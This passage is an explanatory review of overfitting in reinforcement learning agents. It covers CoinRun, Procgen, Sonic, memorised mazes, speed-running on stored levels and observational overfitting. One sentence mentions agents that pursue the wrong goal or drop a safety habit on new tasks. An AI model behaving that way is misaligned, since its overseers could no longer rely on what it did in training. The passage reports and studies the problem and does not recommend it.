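# Overfitting of reinforcement learning agents to a limited set of training tasks

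## How an agent can master its training tasks and fail on new ones

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some world, such as a maze, a video game, a simulated robot or an online shop, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares the method to teaching a dog to sit by rewarding it when it does. Agents trained this way have reached superhuman scores on all the Atari games in the field's most widely used test suite.

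An agent can also score perfectly on every task it has practised and then fail on a new one that a person would find hardly different. This is overfitting, in which the agent learns the particulars of its training tasks and misses what they have in common. Lyle compares it to a pupil who has memorised the multiplication tables and answers quickly, but cannot multiply numbers outside the tables without learning the method. Overfitting matters for using agents outside the laboratory because training usually happens in a simulator. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) argues that when engineers have to build the simulator from existing data, it will only ever be approximately correct, so some mismatch with the real world is inevitable.

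### Agents, tasks and contexts

At each step, an agent receives an observation (in a game, the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (a button). The action leads to a new situation and a reward, which is often zero. One run from start to finish is called an episode. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built to study overfitting. In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and earns a fixed reward for collecting a coin at the far right. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

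An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Training therefore strengthens any rule that earns reward on the training tasks, including one that works only on those tasks.

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a distribution $p(s_0)$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return (total reward).

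One such process describes one task, which is a concrete problem with its own starting state, dynamics and reward, such as a level in a game. The environment is the wider world that a family of tasks shares, including its rules, observations and possible actions. Describing new tasks requires a model of the whole family. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context $c$ to the state. The context is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and can affect the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and what the agent observes. It stays fixed during the episode, so the transition function gives probability zero to any move from $c$ to a different $c'$. The agent may or may not be able to see the context.

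In a game where a program builds each level from a random seed, the context is that seed. Kirk and colleagues also give a medical example in which the context is the patient. Patients react differently to the same treatment, and a system trained on some patients has to treat others.

The agent does not get to train on the whole family. It trains on a subset of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, usually a random sample, and the question is how it will do across all of them. Write $J(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the task with context $c$. The generalisation gap is then

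$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}[J(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}[J(\pi, c)],$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution $p$ restricted to the training contexts and rescaled to sum to one. In words, it is the average reward on the training tasks minus the average reward over the whole task distribution. An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 4 over all levels has a gap of 5. Strictly, the second average includes the training levels too, but CoinRun has $2^{32}$ possible seeds, so a few hundred of them make no difference.

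The gap between training and test performance can mislead on its own. An agent that presses buttons at random plays every level equally badly and has a gap of about zero. A small gap can also hide a real weakness if the test tasks are easier than the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test score. They add that an engineer who needs to know in advance how an agent will behave after deployment may prefer the algorithm with the smaller gap when test scores are equal, or even when its test score is somewhat lower.

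### Many steps, few tasks

The task budget is the number of distinct tasks available for training. It differs from the number of steps the agent takes in those tasks, which can be very large even when the task budget is small. For example, an agent that trains for 200 million steps on 200 CoinRun levels takes an average of a million steps per level. Since an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, the agent attempts each level at least 1,000 times on average.

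By comparison, the CoinRun agents that met a new level in every episode went through about two million levels in 256 million steps, or roughly 128 steps per level. Their total amount of practice was similar, but they had almost no chance to benefit from remembering a particular level.

Published experiments fall between these extremes. Procgen is a suite of 16 games in which a program generates each level from a random seed. To test generalisation on the hard setting, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, recommend 500 training levels and train for 200 million steps. For the easy setting, which needs less computation, they recommend 200 levels and 25 million steps. Agents still get an average of 400,000 steps per level on the hard setting and 125,000 on the easy one.

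Training longer on the same levels eventually stops improving an agent's performance on new ones. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) trained a single policy on 47 levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held back 11 others for testing. After about 50 million steps, the policy was still improving on the training levels but not on the test levels.

How far a task budget goes also depends on how much the tasks vary. Task-distribution complexity covers four aspects of that variation: the number of independent factors (layout, colour, friction, the goal), the spread of each factor, the number of separate clusters into which the tasks fall, and the difficulty of single tasks. They can come apart. In one of the CoinRun study's additional environments, a program draws square mazes with sides anywhere from 3 to 25 cells. If it drew only sides of 3 to 5 and of 23 to 25,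 the spread would be unchanged but the mazes would form two clusters. A statistician calls a distribution of that sort multimodal, each cluster being a mode. (The word has an unrelated use in AI, for systems that mix text, images and sound.)

Researchers have studied some of these factors more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary what the agent observes, while only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. New layouts and colours are easier to program than new physics. As a result, much of what the field knows about generalisation concerns agents that face a familiar world with a new layout or new colours. Procgen and similar environments have a second limitation. A single seed determines everything about a level, so an experimenter who can choose only the seed cannot vary one factor while holding the others fixed to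 find out which one the agent failed on.

### Three tests of rising severity

The mildest test is the in-distribution test, which uses unseen tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, usually new levels from the same generator. It is the counterpart of the held-out test set in other branches of machine learning, and it detects an agent that has memorised its training levels. It is much worse at detecting an agent that relies on a regularity common to all the generator's levels, because the test levels share that regularity.

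An out-of-distribution test uses kinds of tasks that the training distribution did not produce. Kirk and colleagues distinguish these tasks by how far they depart from training. If every small room in training has a red door and every large room a blue one, a small room with a blue door is a new combination of familiar values. A room larger than any in training is harder because the agent must extrapolate. Moving a robot from simulation to reality is also an out-of-distribution test.

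"Severity" here means distance from the training distribution, not difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, separated the two by making Atari games easier. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, they stopped all the cars, which should not hinder an agent that has learned to cross a road. They made one broadly similar change to each of 15 games, then tested trained agents and people who had practised only the original game. The people's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, while the agents' scores mostly fell. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance on 10 games.

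The most severe test puts the agent in a new environment with different kinds of observations and actions. An agent trained to buy goods on a website might have to find and move objects around a house. The contextual decision process assumes a fixed set of actions, so it does not cover this test, and it is unclear how much of a policy, if any, should carry over. The test has become important for language-model agents, which are pretrained language models that act over several turns. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measure transfer to new environments separately from performance on new tasks within one environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also studies transfer to unseen environments.

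All three tests are usually zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no practice on the test tasks before it is scored. The Sonic benchmark instead allows a million steps on each test level, so it measures how fast an agent learns a new level rather than how well it plays one without practice.

### How testing on the training games hid the problem

For years hardly anyone ran even the mildest of these tests, partly because of how the field framed its subject. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) points out that the formal problem usually has no separate training and testing stages, and the agent learns continually while trying to collect as much reward as it can. In that tradition, "generalisation" meant coping with unfamiliar states of the same process. If an agent will only ever play one game, its score in that game is the right measure.

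*The Arcade Learning Environment*, by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, describes the main benchmark, of the same name, which lets a program play Atari 2600 games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game. Each game varied very little because the original console had no source of randomness. A game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always led to the same result. The benchmark still looked like a demanding test of general ability because the games differed greatly from one another.

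A program named Brute showed how well an agent can score in games without chance by memorizing action sequences. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that Brute stores every history it has played in a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and the screens that followed. In a game without chance, one visit to a branch is enough to know its exact reward. Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to value each action, replays the best sequence found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in case there is something better. It never has to interpret the screen, since the actions already determine what the screen will show. According to Zhang and colleagues, this search over fixed action sequences beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

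That figure depends on the scoring protocol. In Machado and colleagues' own comparison on five games, Brute came first on only two. It scored 6,909 on Asterix and 1,432 on Space Invaders, against 3,501 and 673 for DQN, the first learning algorithm to play a large share of the Atari games at human level. On Freeway, Brute scored only 1.1 points to DQN's 32.2. Still, Brute ignores the screen, so even two wins show that the benchmark does not measure what its users thought it did.

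Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. Brute's score fell sharply, to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely changed, at 3,123 and 687. DQN was therefore not replaying a fixed sequence of actions, but the test did not measure whether it could play a level it had never seen. An agent can respond to the screen and still have memorised what to do at each screen in its training levels. A repeated action leaves such an agent at another of those screens. In their maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that added randomness of this kind did not reliably prevent overfitting or even reveal it.

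When reinforcement learning researchers tested agents on their training tasks, they also seldom used the techniques against overfitting that were standard in other branches of machine learning, such as penalising large weights in the network or switching off parts of it at random during training. The CoinRun study suggests that this was probably because the techniques have no visible benefit when the training set and the test set are the same.

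In 2018 several groups began to separate training tasks from test tasks. Nichol and colleagues remarked that the field tended to "train on the test set" and offered a benchmark with separate training and test levels from the Sonic games. The maze study and CoinRun followed within the year. But Blüml and colleagues were still objecting in 2025 to benchmarks that use identical environments to train and score agents, and in 2026 Xi and colleagues found that most evaluations of language-model agents also used the same environments for both, sometimes with the same tasks.

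Researchers have explained the failure on new tasks in four ways. The simplest is that the agent sees so few tasks that it can earn full reward by memorising them. Another is that the agent relies on irrelevant features in its observations that coincided with reward in the training tasks but do not elsewhere. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that standard training ignores the agent's uncertainty about tasks it has not seen, so the resulting policy commits to one guess when it should try several. The last concerns failures that training on a wider range of tasks does not correct, in which the agent performs new tasks skilfully but pursues the wrong goal, or drops a safety habit it showed in training.

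## The view that agents see too few tasks

Researchers who attribute overfitting to a shortage of tasks start from the fact that an agent doesn't need to learn anything else if it can earn full reward by memorizing its training levels. With a hundred levels, rules like "in this level, jump here" earn as much reward as a general rule for clearing obstacles. Learning a separate answer for each level takes longer as levels are added, but learning the general rule does not.

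The argument comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. A network trained on only fifty photographs will probably do badly on new ones. Researchers disagree about what counts as an example for an agent that acts. If each screen is an example, agents have hundreds of millions of them. Zhang and colleagues suggested that overfitting might have been less of a worry for their networks, which were small by the standards of supervised learning and met far more distinct states. The opposing view is that screens from one level are near-copies of each other, so the sample size is the number of levels. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), which concerns the generation of tasks for teams of agents, summarises single-agent research as showing that generalisation depends on the number of distinct training instances rather than the number of steps.

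Experimenters can easily test that claim by fixing the number of training steps, varying the number of training levels and scoring the agent on new levels. The classic experiments date from 2018 to 2020, so their exact level counts are specific to the networks and algorithms of that time.

### Mazes learned by heart

Zhang and colleagues built small grid mazes in which an agent collects objects with positive reward and avoids objects with negative reward. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on other mazes from the same generator.

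The agents reached the optimal training score with all four training sets, so nobody could have told them apart by their training scores. On new mazes of the simplest type, the best agents averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. An untrained agent would score below zero, because running out of time costs a point.

The same group then measured how much an agent could memorise. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with a fixed probability. The maze's seed determined the flips, so the flips were the same whenever the agent returned to that maze. At a probability of one half, an agent can't tell an object's value from its appearance, so it can score well only by recognising the maze and remembering which objects are good there.

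Agents did this easily, scoring 2.1 on 10 or 100 scrambled mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000. On new mazes with ordinary rewards, the same agents scored between −0.6 and −0.1.

This is strong evidence that an agent can memorise a thousand mazes, but weaker evidence that agents do so when a general rule is available. With ordinary rewards, training on 1,000 mazes was enough for a score of 2.0 on new ones, although the same network could have memorised all 1,000. A full account has to explain why the agent learned the general rule while it still had room to memorise.

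Zhang and colleagues also tried the usual safeguards on these mazes, including sticky actions and starting the agent from a random place in the maze. Training with random starts raised test scores a little, but the agents still learned the scrambled mazes almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave much the same result, alone or combined with random starts.

The safeguards also failed to detect overfitting. Agents that had trained without added randomness kept their high scores when the experimenters added it to the training mazes, even if those agents failed on new mazes, so only tests on unseen mazes revealed the problem. A repeated action usually shifts the agent by only one cell, and convolutional networks, the standard design for images, tolerate small shifts. Changing the starting place also leaves the agent in a maze it already knows.

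### Level counts in CoinRun and Procgen

In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited number of levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They ran the whole experiment five times with new training sets, first using the three-layer network from early Atari work and then a deeper one from the IMPALA agent. The table shows some of the average scores, where 100 means collecting the coin in every level.

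| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | IMPALA network, training levels | IMPALA network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

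The three-layer network overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting was still visible at 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues noted that earlier research on transfer had used far fewer levels.

One of their two additional environments, a set of random mazes, required even more training levels for agents to generalize. The agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of maze around it. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92 on those and 68 on new ones. At 16,000 mazes the scores were 99 and 87, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000. The other environment was a harder version of CoinRun with many coins scattered over platforms. After 2 billion steps on 100 levels, agents averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. At 6,400 levels the two scores were nearly equal, 11.7 and 11.4.

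Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost all the games, which suggests that CoinRun and its relatives were not odd cases. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The standard test trains agents on 500 levels, near the point where generalisation begins, so most later Procgen results come from agents that are deliberately given too few levels.

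The Procgen team also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agent began each episode on the first level and moved to the next whenever it succeeded, roughly as in an Atari game. In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels, which the Procgen paper calls "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the team then chose the levels at random, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

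### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because the network has more to fit. But in CoinRun's platform version and many Procgen games, the training score eventually rose as the number of training levels grew. In the platform version, the score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000.

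Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A supervised learner receives the correct answer with every example, but an agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn anything from a level. A large set of levels includes easy ones, where near-random play sometimes succeeds. If the skills learned there generalise to harder levels, the agent begins to find rewards in those too, which raises its training score.

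The Procgen team tested the opposite extreme by training agents on a single hand-picked hard level in each of eight games. The agents averaged zero reward after 200 million steps. Training on too few levels can therefore keep an agent from memorising a solution, let alone learning one that generalises. The dip at 1,600 platform levels may occur because that is too many levels to memorise in the time available but too few to teach the general skill, though the experiment did not test this directly.

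### How reusing levels rewards speed-running

Better exploration would help an agent find reward, but it would not remove the incentive to memorise. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) proved in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that reusing a finite set of levels changes the game the agent effectively plays, however it explores.

Consider a character standing on a ledge in a platform game, with the ground beyond it out of view. For a first-time player, what lies there is a matter of chance. In a stored level it is already settled, and the same sequence of actions will always lead to the same result. Bertran and colleagues call such a level an instance. If the agent trains on a set $I$ of instances, the probability of the next state $s'$ and reward $r$ is

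$$T^I(s', r \mid H_t, a_t) = \sum_{i \in I} p(i \mid H_t, I)\; T^i(s', r \mid a_0, \ldots, a_t),$$

where $H_t$ is everything that has happened so far in the episode, $p(i \mid H_t, I)$ is the probability that the agent is in level $i$ given that history, and $T^i$ puts all its probability on a single outcome. The only uncertainty left is which level this is. Once the history settles that question, the future is fully predictable.

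In the real game, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. But when an agent trains on a limited set of levels, the history also contains clues about which level it is in, and the agent can earn more reward in training by using them. This effect fades as the set grows, and averaging over all the levels the generator could make recovers the true dynamics.

The best policy for the training set therefore identifies the level and then repeats memorized moves. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speed-running, in which people who know a game perfectly race through it with a rehearsed sequence of moves. A speed-runner takes a running jump at a ledge where a careful player would slow down, because the speed-runner knows the landing is safe. Since agents usually discount later rewards, caution on a known level lowers their return, so training makes them less cautious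 there.

A simpler example in the paper uses a row of slot machines. Suppose there are ten, and that one pays out 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time (figures chosen here for illustration). The best general policy is to play the good machine every time, which wins on 60% of plays. If one session is recorded, the result of every possible play is fixed. On about 95% of plays at least one machine will pay, and an agent that has memorised the session can pick it. In a new session, the memorised choices win only about 31% of the time, while the general policy still wins about 60%. Optimising the agent further on the recorded session would therefore make it perform worse in new ones.

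Bertran and colleagues looked for the same pattern in CoinRun, where the reward for the coin was 10. A baseline agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 and 9.05 on new ones. In successful episodes on the 500 levels, which lasted about 45 to 50 steps, the agent trained on unlimited levels took an average of 4.65 more steps than the baseline. This is modest evidence because the difference varied a great deal from level to level, but it is consistent with the agent having learned to act carefully because what lies ahead is uncertain.

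The clues that identify a level are difficult to remove. An experimenter can vary visual clues, such as the background theme, but others are part of the level's structure. For example, it may be the only level in the set with two enemies before the first platform. When part of the game is hidden, the agent needs to remember what it has seen to judge its situation, and those memories also identify the level. Bertran and colleagues' bound on the generalization gap loosens as the policy carries more information about the training levels and tightens as the number of those levels grows.

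### Level counts since 2020

Later experiments repeated the basic result in new settings, with counts that differ widely.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) tested agents in four grid games with two to eight players: harvesting apples that regrow, navigating traffic, cooking soup together and capturing the other team's flag. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. In all four games, the generalisation gap approached zero at about 1,000 levels.

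In the flag game, agents trained on more levels played better on new ones. McKee and colleagues rated the agents on the Elo scale used in chess, where a higher rating means a stronger player. On new levels, ratings rose from 258 for agents trained on one level to 1,248 with 100 levels, 1,349 with 1,000 and 1,369 with 10,000. On a level that all the agents had trained on, ratings peaked at 1,245 with 100 levels and fell to 1,124 with 10,000. Much like the careful CoinRun agent, agents with broader training had lost some of their advantage on a familiar level.

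The number of training levels is also harder to interpret when agents play together. In the traffic game, an agent's reward on new levels depended on how many levels it and its companions had each trained on. A group can have too few training levels even if one member has trained on many.

Another weakness of a raw count, as McKee and colleagues acknowledge, is that levels can differ in ways that do not matter to the agent. An agent may learn little more from ten thousand mazes that differ only in a distant corner than from one. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) compared several tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, with two Procgen games. About 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, while the Procgen games needed more than 10,000. Andres and colleagues link this difference to the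 greater variety of Procgen levels. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the Procgen curves came from the original study, while the MiniGrid agents used a different training method and at most a tenth as many steps.

The newest curves of performance against training-set size come from *Stack more levels* (2026). It trained three kinds of *Super Mario* agent, with rewards that favoured running, collecting coins or killing enemies, and tested them on 1,000 new levels. As the training set grew from 100 levels to 50,000, the runner's win rate rose from 9.1% to 64.8% and the collector's from 20.2% to 85.5%.

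These results support the basic claim but also show its limits. The runner reached 63.0% with 10,000 levels and gained less than two points from the next 40,000, so it still lost about a third of new levels. The killer fell from 82.3% with 10,000 levels to 68.0% with 50,000. All the agents had the same number of steps, so a larger set meant fewer visits to each level. *Stack more levels* suggests that fighting enemies is risky and may take more practice to learn reliably than running or collecting. If so, more levels help only when the agent also has enough time to learn from them.

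Procgen is still used largely in its original form. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses 200 training levels on the easy setting, which it describes as the standard protocol. Agents trained under those conditions still fail as they did in 2019. In Heist, one of Procgen's 16 games, the player has to find coloured keys in a maze, open locks and steal a gem. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 Heist levels and compared them with a player that presses buttons at random.

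After 8 million steps, Keshari's agents solved about 44% of the training levels and 29% of new ones. After 25 million, they solved 69% of the training levels and 30% of new ones. Random play solved about 32% of the new levels, so the extra training helped only on the training levels. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the number of steps was not the only difference. Keshari's agents were weaker overall than standard ones, but agents in the original Procgen study did no better on new Heist levels by the end of training. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) ranks Heist and Procgen's maze game as the suite's hardest for generalisation, and reports that until recently agents had barely improved on random play in either.

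### What a better learner can do with the same levels

One objection to this view is that different agents get very different results from the same levels. In CoinRun, the IMPALA network trained on 500 levels scored 80 on new ones, ten points more than the three-layer network. With 2,000 levels, it did as well as the three-layer network did with an unlimited supply. Its gap between training and test scores at 4,000 levels was about the same as the three-layer network's at 16,000. The number of levels an agent needs in CoinRun therefore depends partly on its network.

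In the maze study, Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it treats an object the same way wherever it appears. This built-in assumption is correct in the ordinary mazes, where an object's value does not depend on its position. After training on 100 ordinary mazes, an enlarged convolutional network scored 1.4 on new ones, while the fully connected network scored 0.9.

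The enlarged network was no worse at memorising. On 10,000 scrambled mazes it reached 1.6 in training, compared with 1.3 for the plain network, yet it still found the general rule more readily. The general rule suited the network's design, which also helps to explain why 1,000 mazes were enough even though the network could have memorised them all.

Network design still affects generalisation in more recent work. In Procgen, wider versions of the IMPALA network generalised better when trained on 500 levels. *Impoola* (2025) added a layer that averages each feature over the whole image, which made the network less sensitive to the exact position of objects. Scores rose significantly across Procgen, most of all in games where the view does not follow the player.

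Cobbe and colleagues also held the network and the 500 CoinRun levels fixed and tried several standard remedies for overfitting:

- A penalty on large weights narrowed the gap noticeably. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped less.
- Image augmentation covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, so the agent could not depend on every detail being visible. It improved scores on new levels.
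- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch of data, gave a significant boost.
- Added randomness helped most. The experimenters either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied, and the two methods worked about equally well.

The last result is compatible with the maze findings, even though random starts and sticky actions did so little there. Random starts slightly raised scores on new mazes, but they did not stop an agent from memorising when that was the only way to earn reward. Cobbe and colleagues also expected the benefit of adding randomness to vary considerably between games, and to be smaller in games that already contained much of it.

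The learner therefore matters, but those who blame the shortage of tasks can still defend their main point, because no improvement to the learner in these experiments helped as much as adding levels. After training on 100 CoinRun levels, both networks scored about 67 on new levels. The better design had an advantage only when there were enough training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues combined image augmentation, batch normalisation and a weight penalty to reduce overfitting, but the result was only slightly better than with any one of them. They suggest that the methods address similar causes. They also had little success combining added randomness with the other methods.

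In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, training on unlimited levels gave a score of 9.05, while their baseline, which already used batch normalisation, scored 7.47 on new levels after training on 500. Adding a weight penalty raised the baseline's score to 7.49, and adding image augmentation as well raised it to 7.99. They then designed a method to counter speed-running. It divided the 500 levels into ten groups, trained a policy for each on top of a shared network, and chose actions using the average of the ten policies, so that a trick that worked in only one group would usually be outweighed by the other nine policies. This agent scored 8.23, which closed about half of the gap between the baseline and training on unlimited levels.

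Some of the remedies may work because they imitate extra levels. Covering parts of the screen turns one image into many, and random actions push the agent into places its learned route would have missed. If so, their success is further evidence that agents train on too few levels. But a shortage of levels cannot fully explain why some networks did better than others with the same levels and the same screens.

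The bottom two rows of the CoinRun table best separate the effect of the number of training levels from the effect of the network. With unlimited levels, the gap between training and test scores closed for both networks, but one scored 90 and the other 98.

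## The view that agents learn irrelevant features

Networks trained on the same CoinRun levels may generalise differently because they rely on different parts of the screen. Signal features, such as a pit in front of the character, are relevant to choosing the right action in every task. Noise features, such as the colour of the sky, predict the right action only by coincidence in the training tasks. A correlation between a noise feature and reward is spurious if it holds in training but not in other tasks.

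In a small training set, irrelevant features often happen to predict the right action. If only one training level has a purple sky, and the character has to jump early in that level, an agent can earn full reward on it by jumping early whenever the sky is purple. If a hundred levels had purple skies, this rule would fail on the ones where jumping early is a mistake.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a noise feature in the Sonic benchmark, where agents train on 47 levels and earn reward for moving right. Their saliency maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures. They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of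 5,000 points.

They attribute this to determinism. An agent that repeats the same moves is in the same place whenever the timer shows the same time, so the timer can indicate the agent's position. Clouds can also indicate its position, because the background moves backwards as the character runs forwards.

To test whether the scoreboard did harm, they covered it with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the 11 test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the three-layer network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was about 40 points, so the improvement is probably real. It is small compared with the 5,000 points agents reached in training, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because test runs began from several places in each level. Agents could still see the clouds and textures.

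### Why one level allows many perfect policies

Song and colleagues turned the Sonic case into a simple model. The underlying task has a state $s$, such as the positions of all the objects, and its dynamics and rewards are the same in every level. Only the appearance changes. In level $\theta$ the agent observes

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s)).$$

The function $f$ produces features that look the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function $g_\theta$ produces features specific to the level, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. Both $f$ and $g_\theta$ carry information about the state, so an agent can act well in a familiar level using either. When an agent relies on $g_\theta$ and then fails in new levels, Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. Since only $g_\theta$ differs between levels, any loss of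 reward in a new level must come from the agent's use of it.

The linear version of the model shows how the agent comes to use it. Song and colleagues took a standard control problem, the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state changes by a linear rule and the controller pays a cost that grows with the square of the state and of the action. They set $f(s) = W_c s$ and $g_\theta(s) = W_\theta s$, where the matrix $W_c$ is the same in every level and $W_\theta$ is random for each level. Neither matrix loses information, which in symbols means $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. The policy is a matrix $K$ that multiplies the observation. If the best action is $Ps$, then in a single level every policy of the form

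$$K_\alpha = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha P W_c^\top & (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

produces the action $\alpha Ps + (1-\alpha)Ps = Ps$, which is perfect for any value of $\alpha$. Only $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the noise, is also perfect in other levels. The training score is the same for all of them, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer that one.

The choice then depends on how training adjusts the weights. Gradient descent, the usual method, takes small steps in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. In the simplest case, where the agent acts only once, every step is a combination of observations from the training levels. Each observation contains both signal and noise, so a step that adds weight to the signal also adds weight to the noise. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the perfect policy with the smallest weights overall, known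 as the minimum-norm solution. If they start at random values, some of the initial weight lies in directions absent from the training observations. Gradient descent cannot remove this weight, which can disturb the agent's actions in a new level.

Song and colleagues analyzed the one-step case with $m$ training levels whose noise features are orthogonal (roughly, unrelated to each other). They calculated that the minimum-norm policy gives the signal $m/(m+1)$ of the weight it should have, which is half with one level and ten elevenths with ten.

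### A worked example

The signal's share can be much smaller when there are many strong noise features. As an invented example, let $s$ be either $+1$ or $-1$, and let the right action be $s$. The agent sees $s$ and $k$ copies of it, but each level fixes whether each copy's sign is flipped. The third copy may always equal $s$ in one level and always equal $-s$ in another. The policy computes a weighted sum of the $k+1$ numbers.

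Write $w_0$ for the weight on $s$, $v_j$ for the weight on copy $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij} = \pm 1$ for the sign of copy $j$ in level $i$. The policy is perfect in level $i$ if

$$w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \varepsilon_{ij} v_j = 1.$$

Each level thus gives one equation in the $k+1$ unknown weights. Suppose that the sign patterns of the $m$ training levels are orthogonal, so that any two levels have the same sign on exactly half of the copies. The minimum-norm solution is the sum of the levels' patterns, each multiplied by the same number $c$. In any training level, that level's own pattern contributes $c(1+k)$ to the action. Each of the other $m-1$ patterns contributes only $c$, from the true signal, because the contributions from the copies cancel out. The total must be 1, so $c = 1/(k+m)$. The true signal receives $c$ from every level, so its weight is $m/(k+m)$.

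With eight copies and one training level, the weight on $s$ is 1/9 and the weight on each copy is 1/9 or −1/9. In training, the nine contributions add up to the right answer. In a new level where four copies have flipped, they add up to only 1/9 of it. If all eight have flipped, the total is −7/9 of the right answer, so the agent acts in the wrong direction.

| Training levels | Weight on the true signal | Mean squared error in new levels |
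|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 8/9 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

The errors are averages over new levels with random signs, and an agent that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. The training score is perfect in every row.

The ninth level must add an independent equation. A level that reverses every sign of the first level works, because adding those two equations gives $w_0 = 1$, and the other equations then force all the copies' weights to zero. With 80 copies instead of eight, the agent would need 81 independent levels to get the same result. In this example, the number of tasks an agent needs therefore depends on how many noise features it sees.

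### More noise and richer pictures

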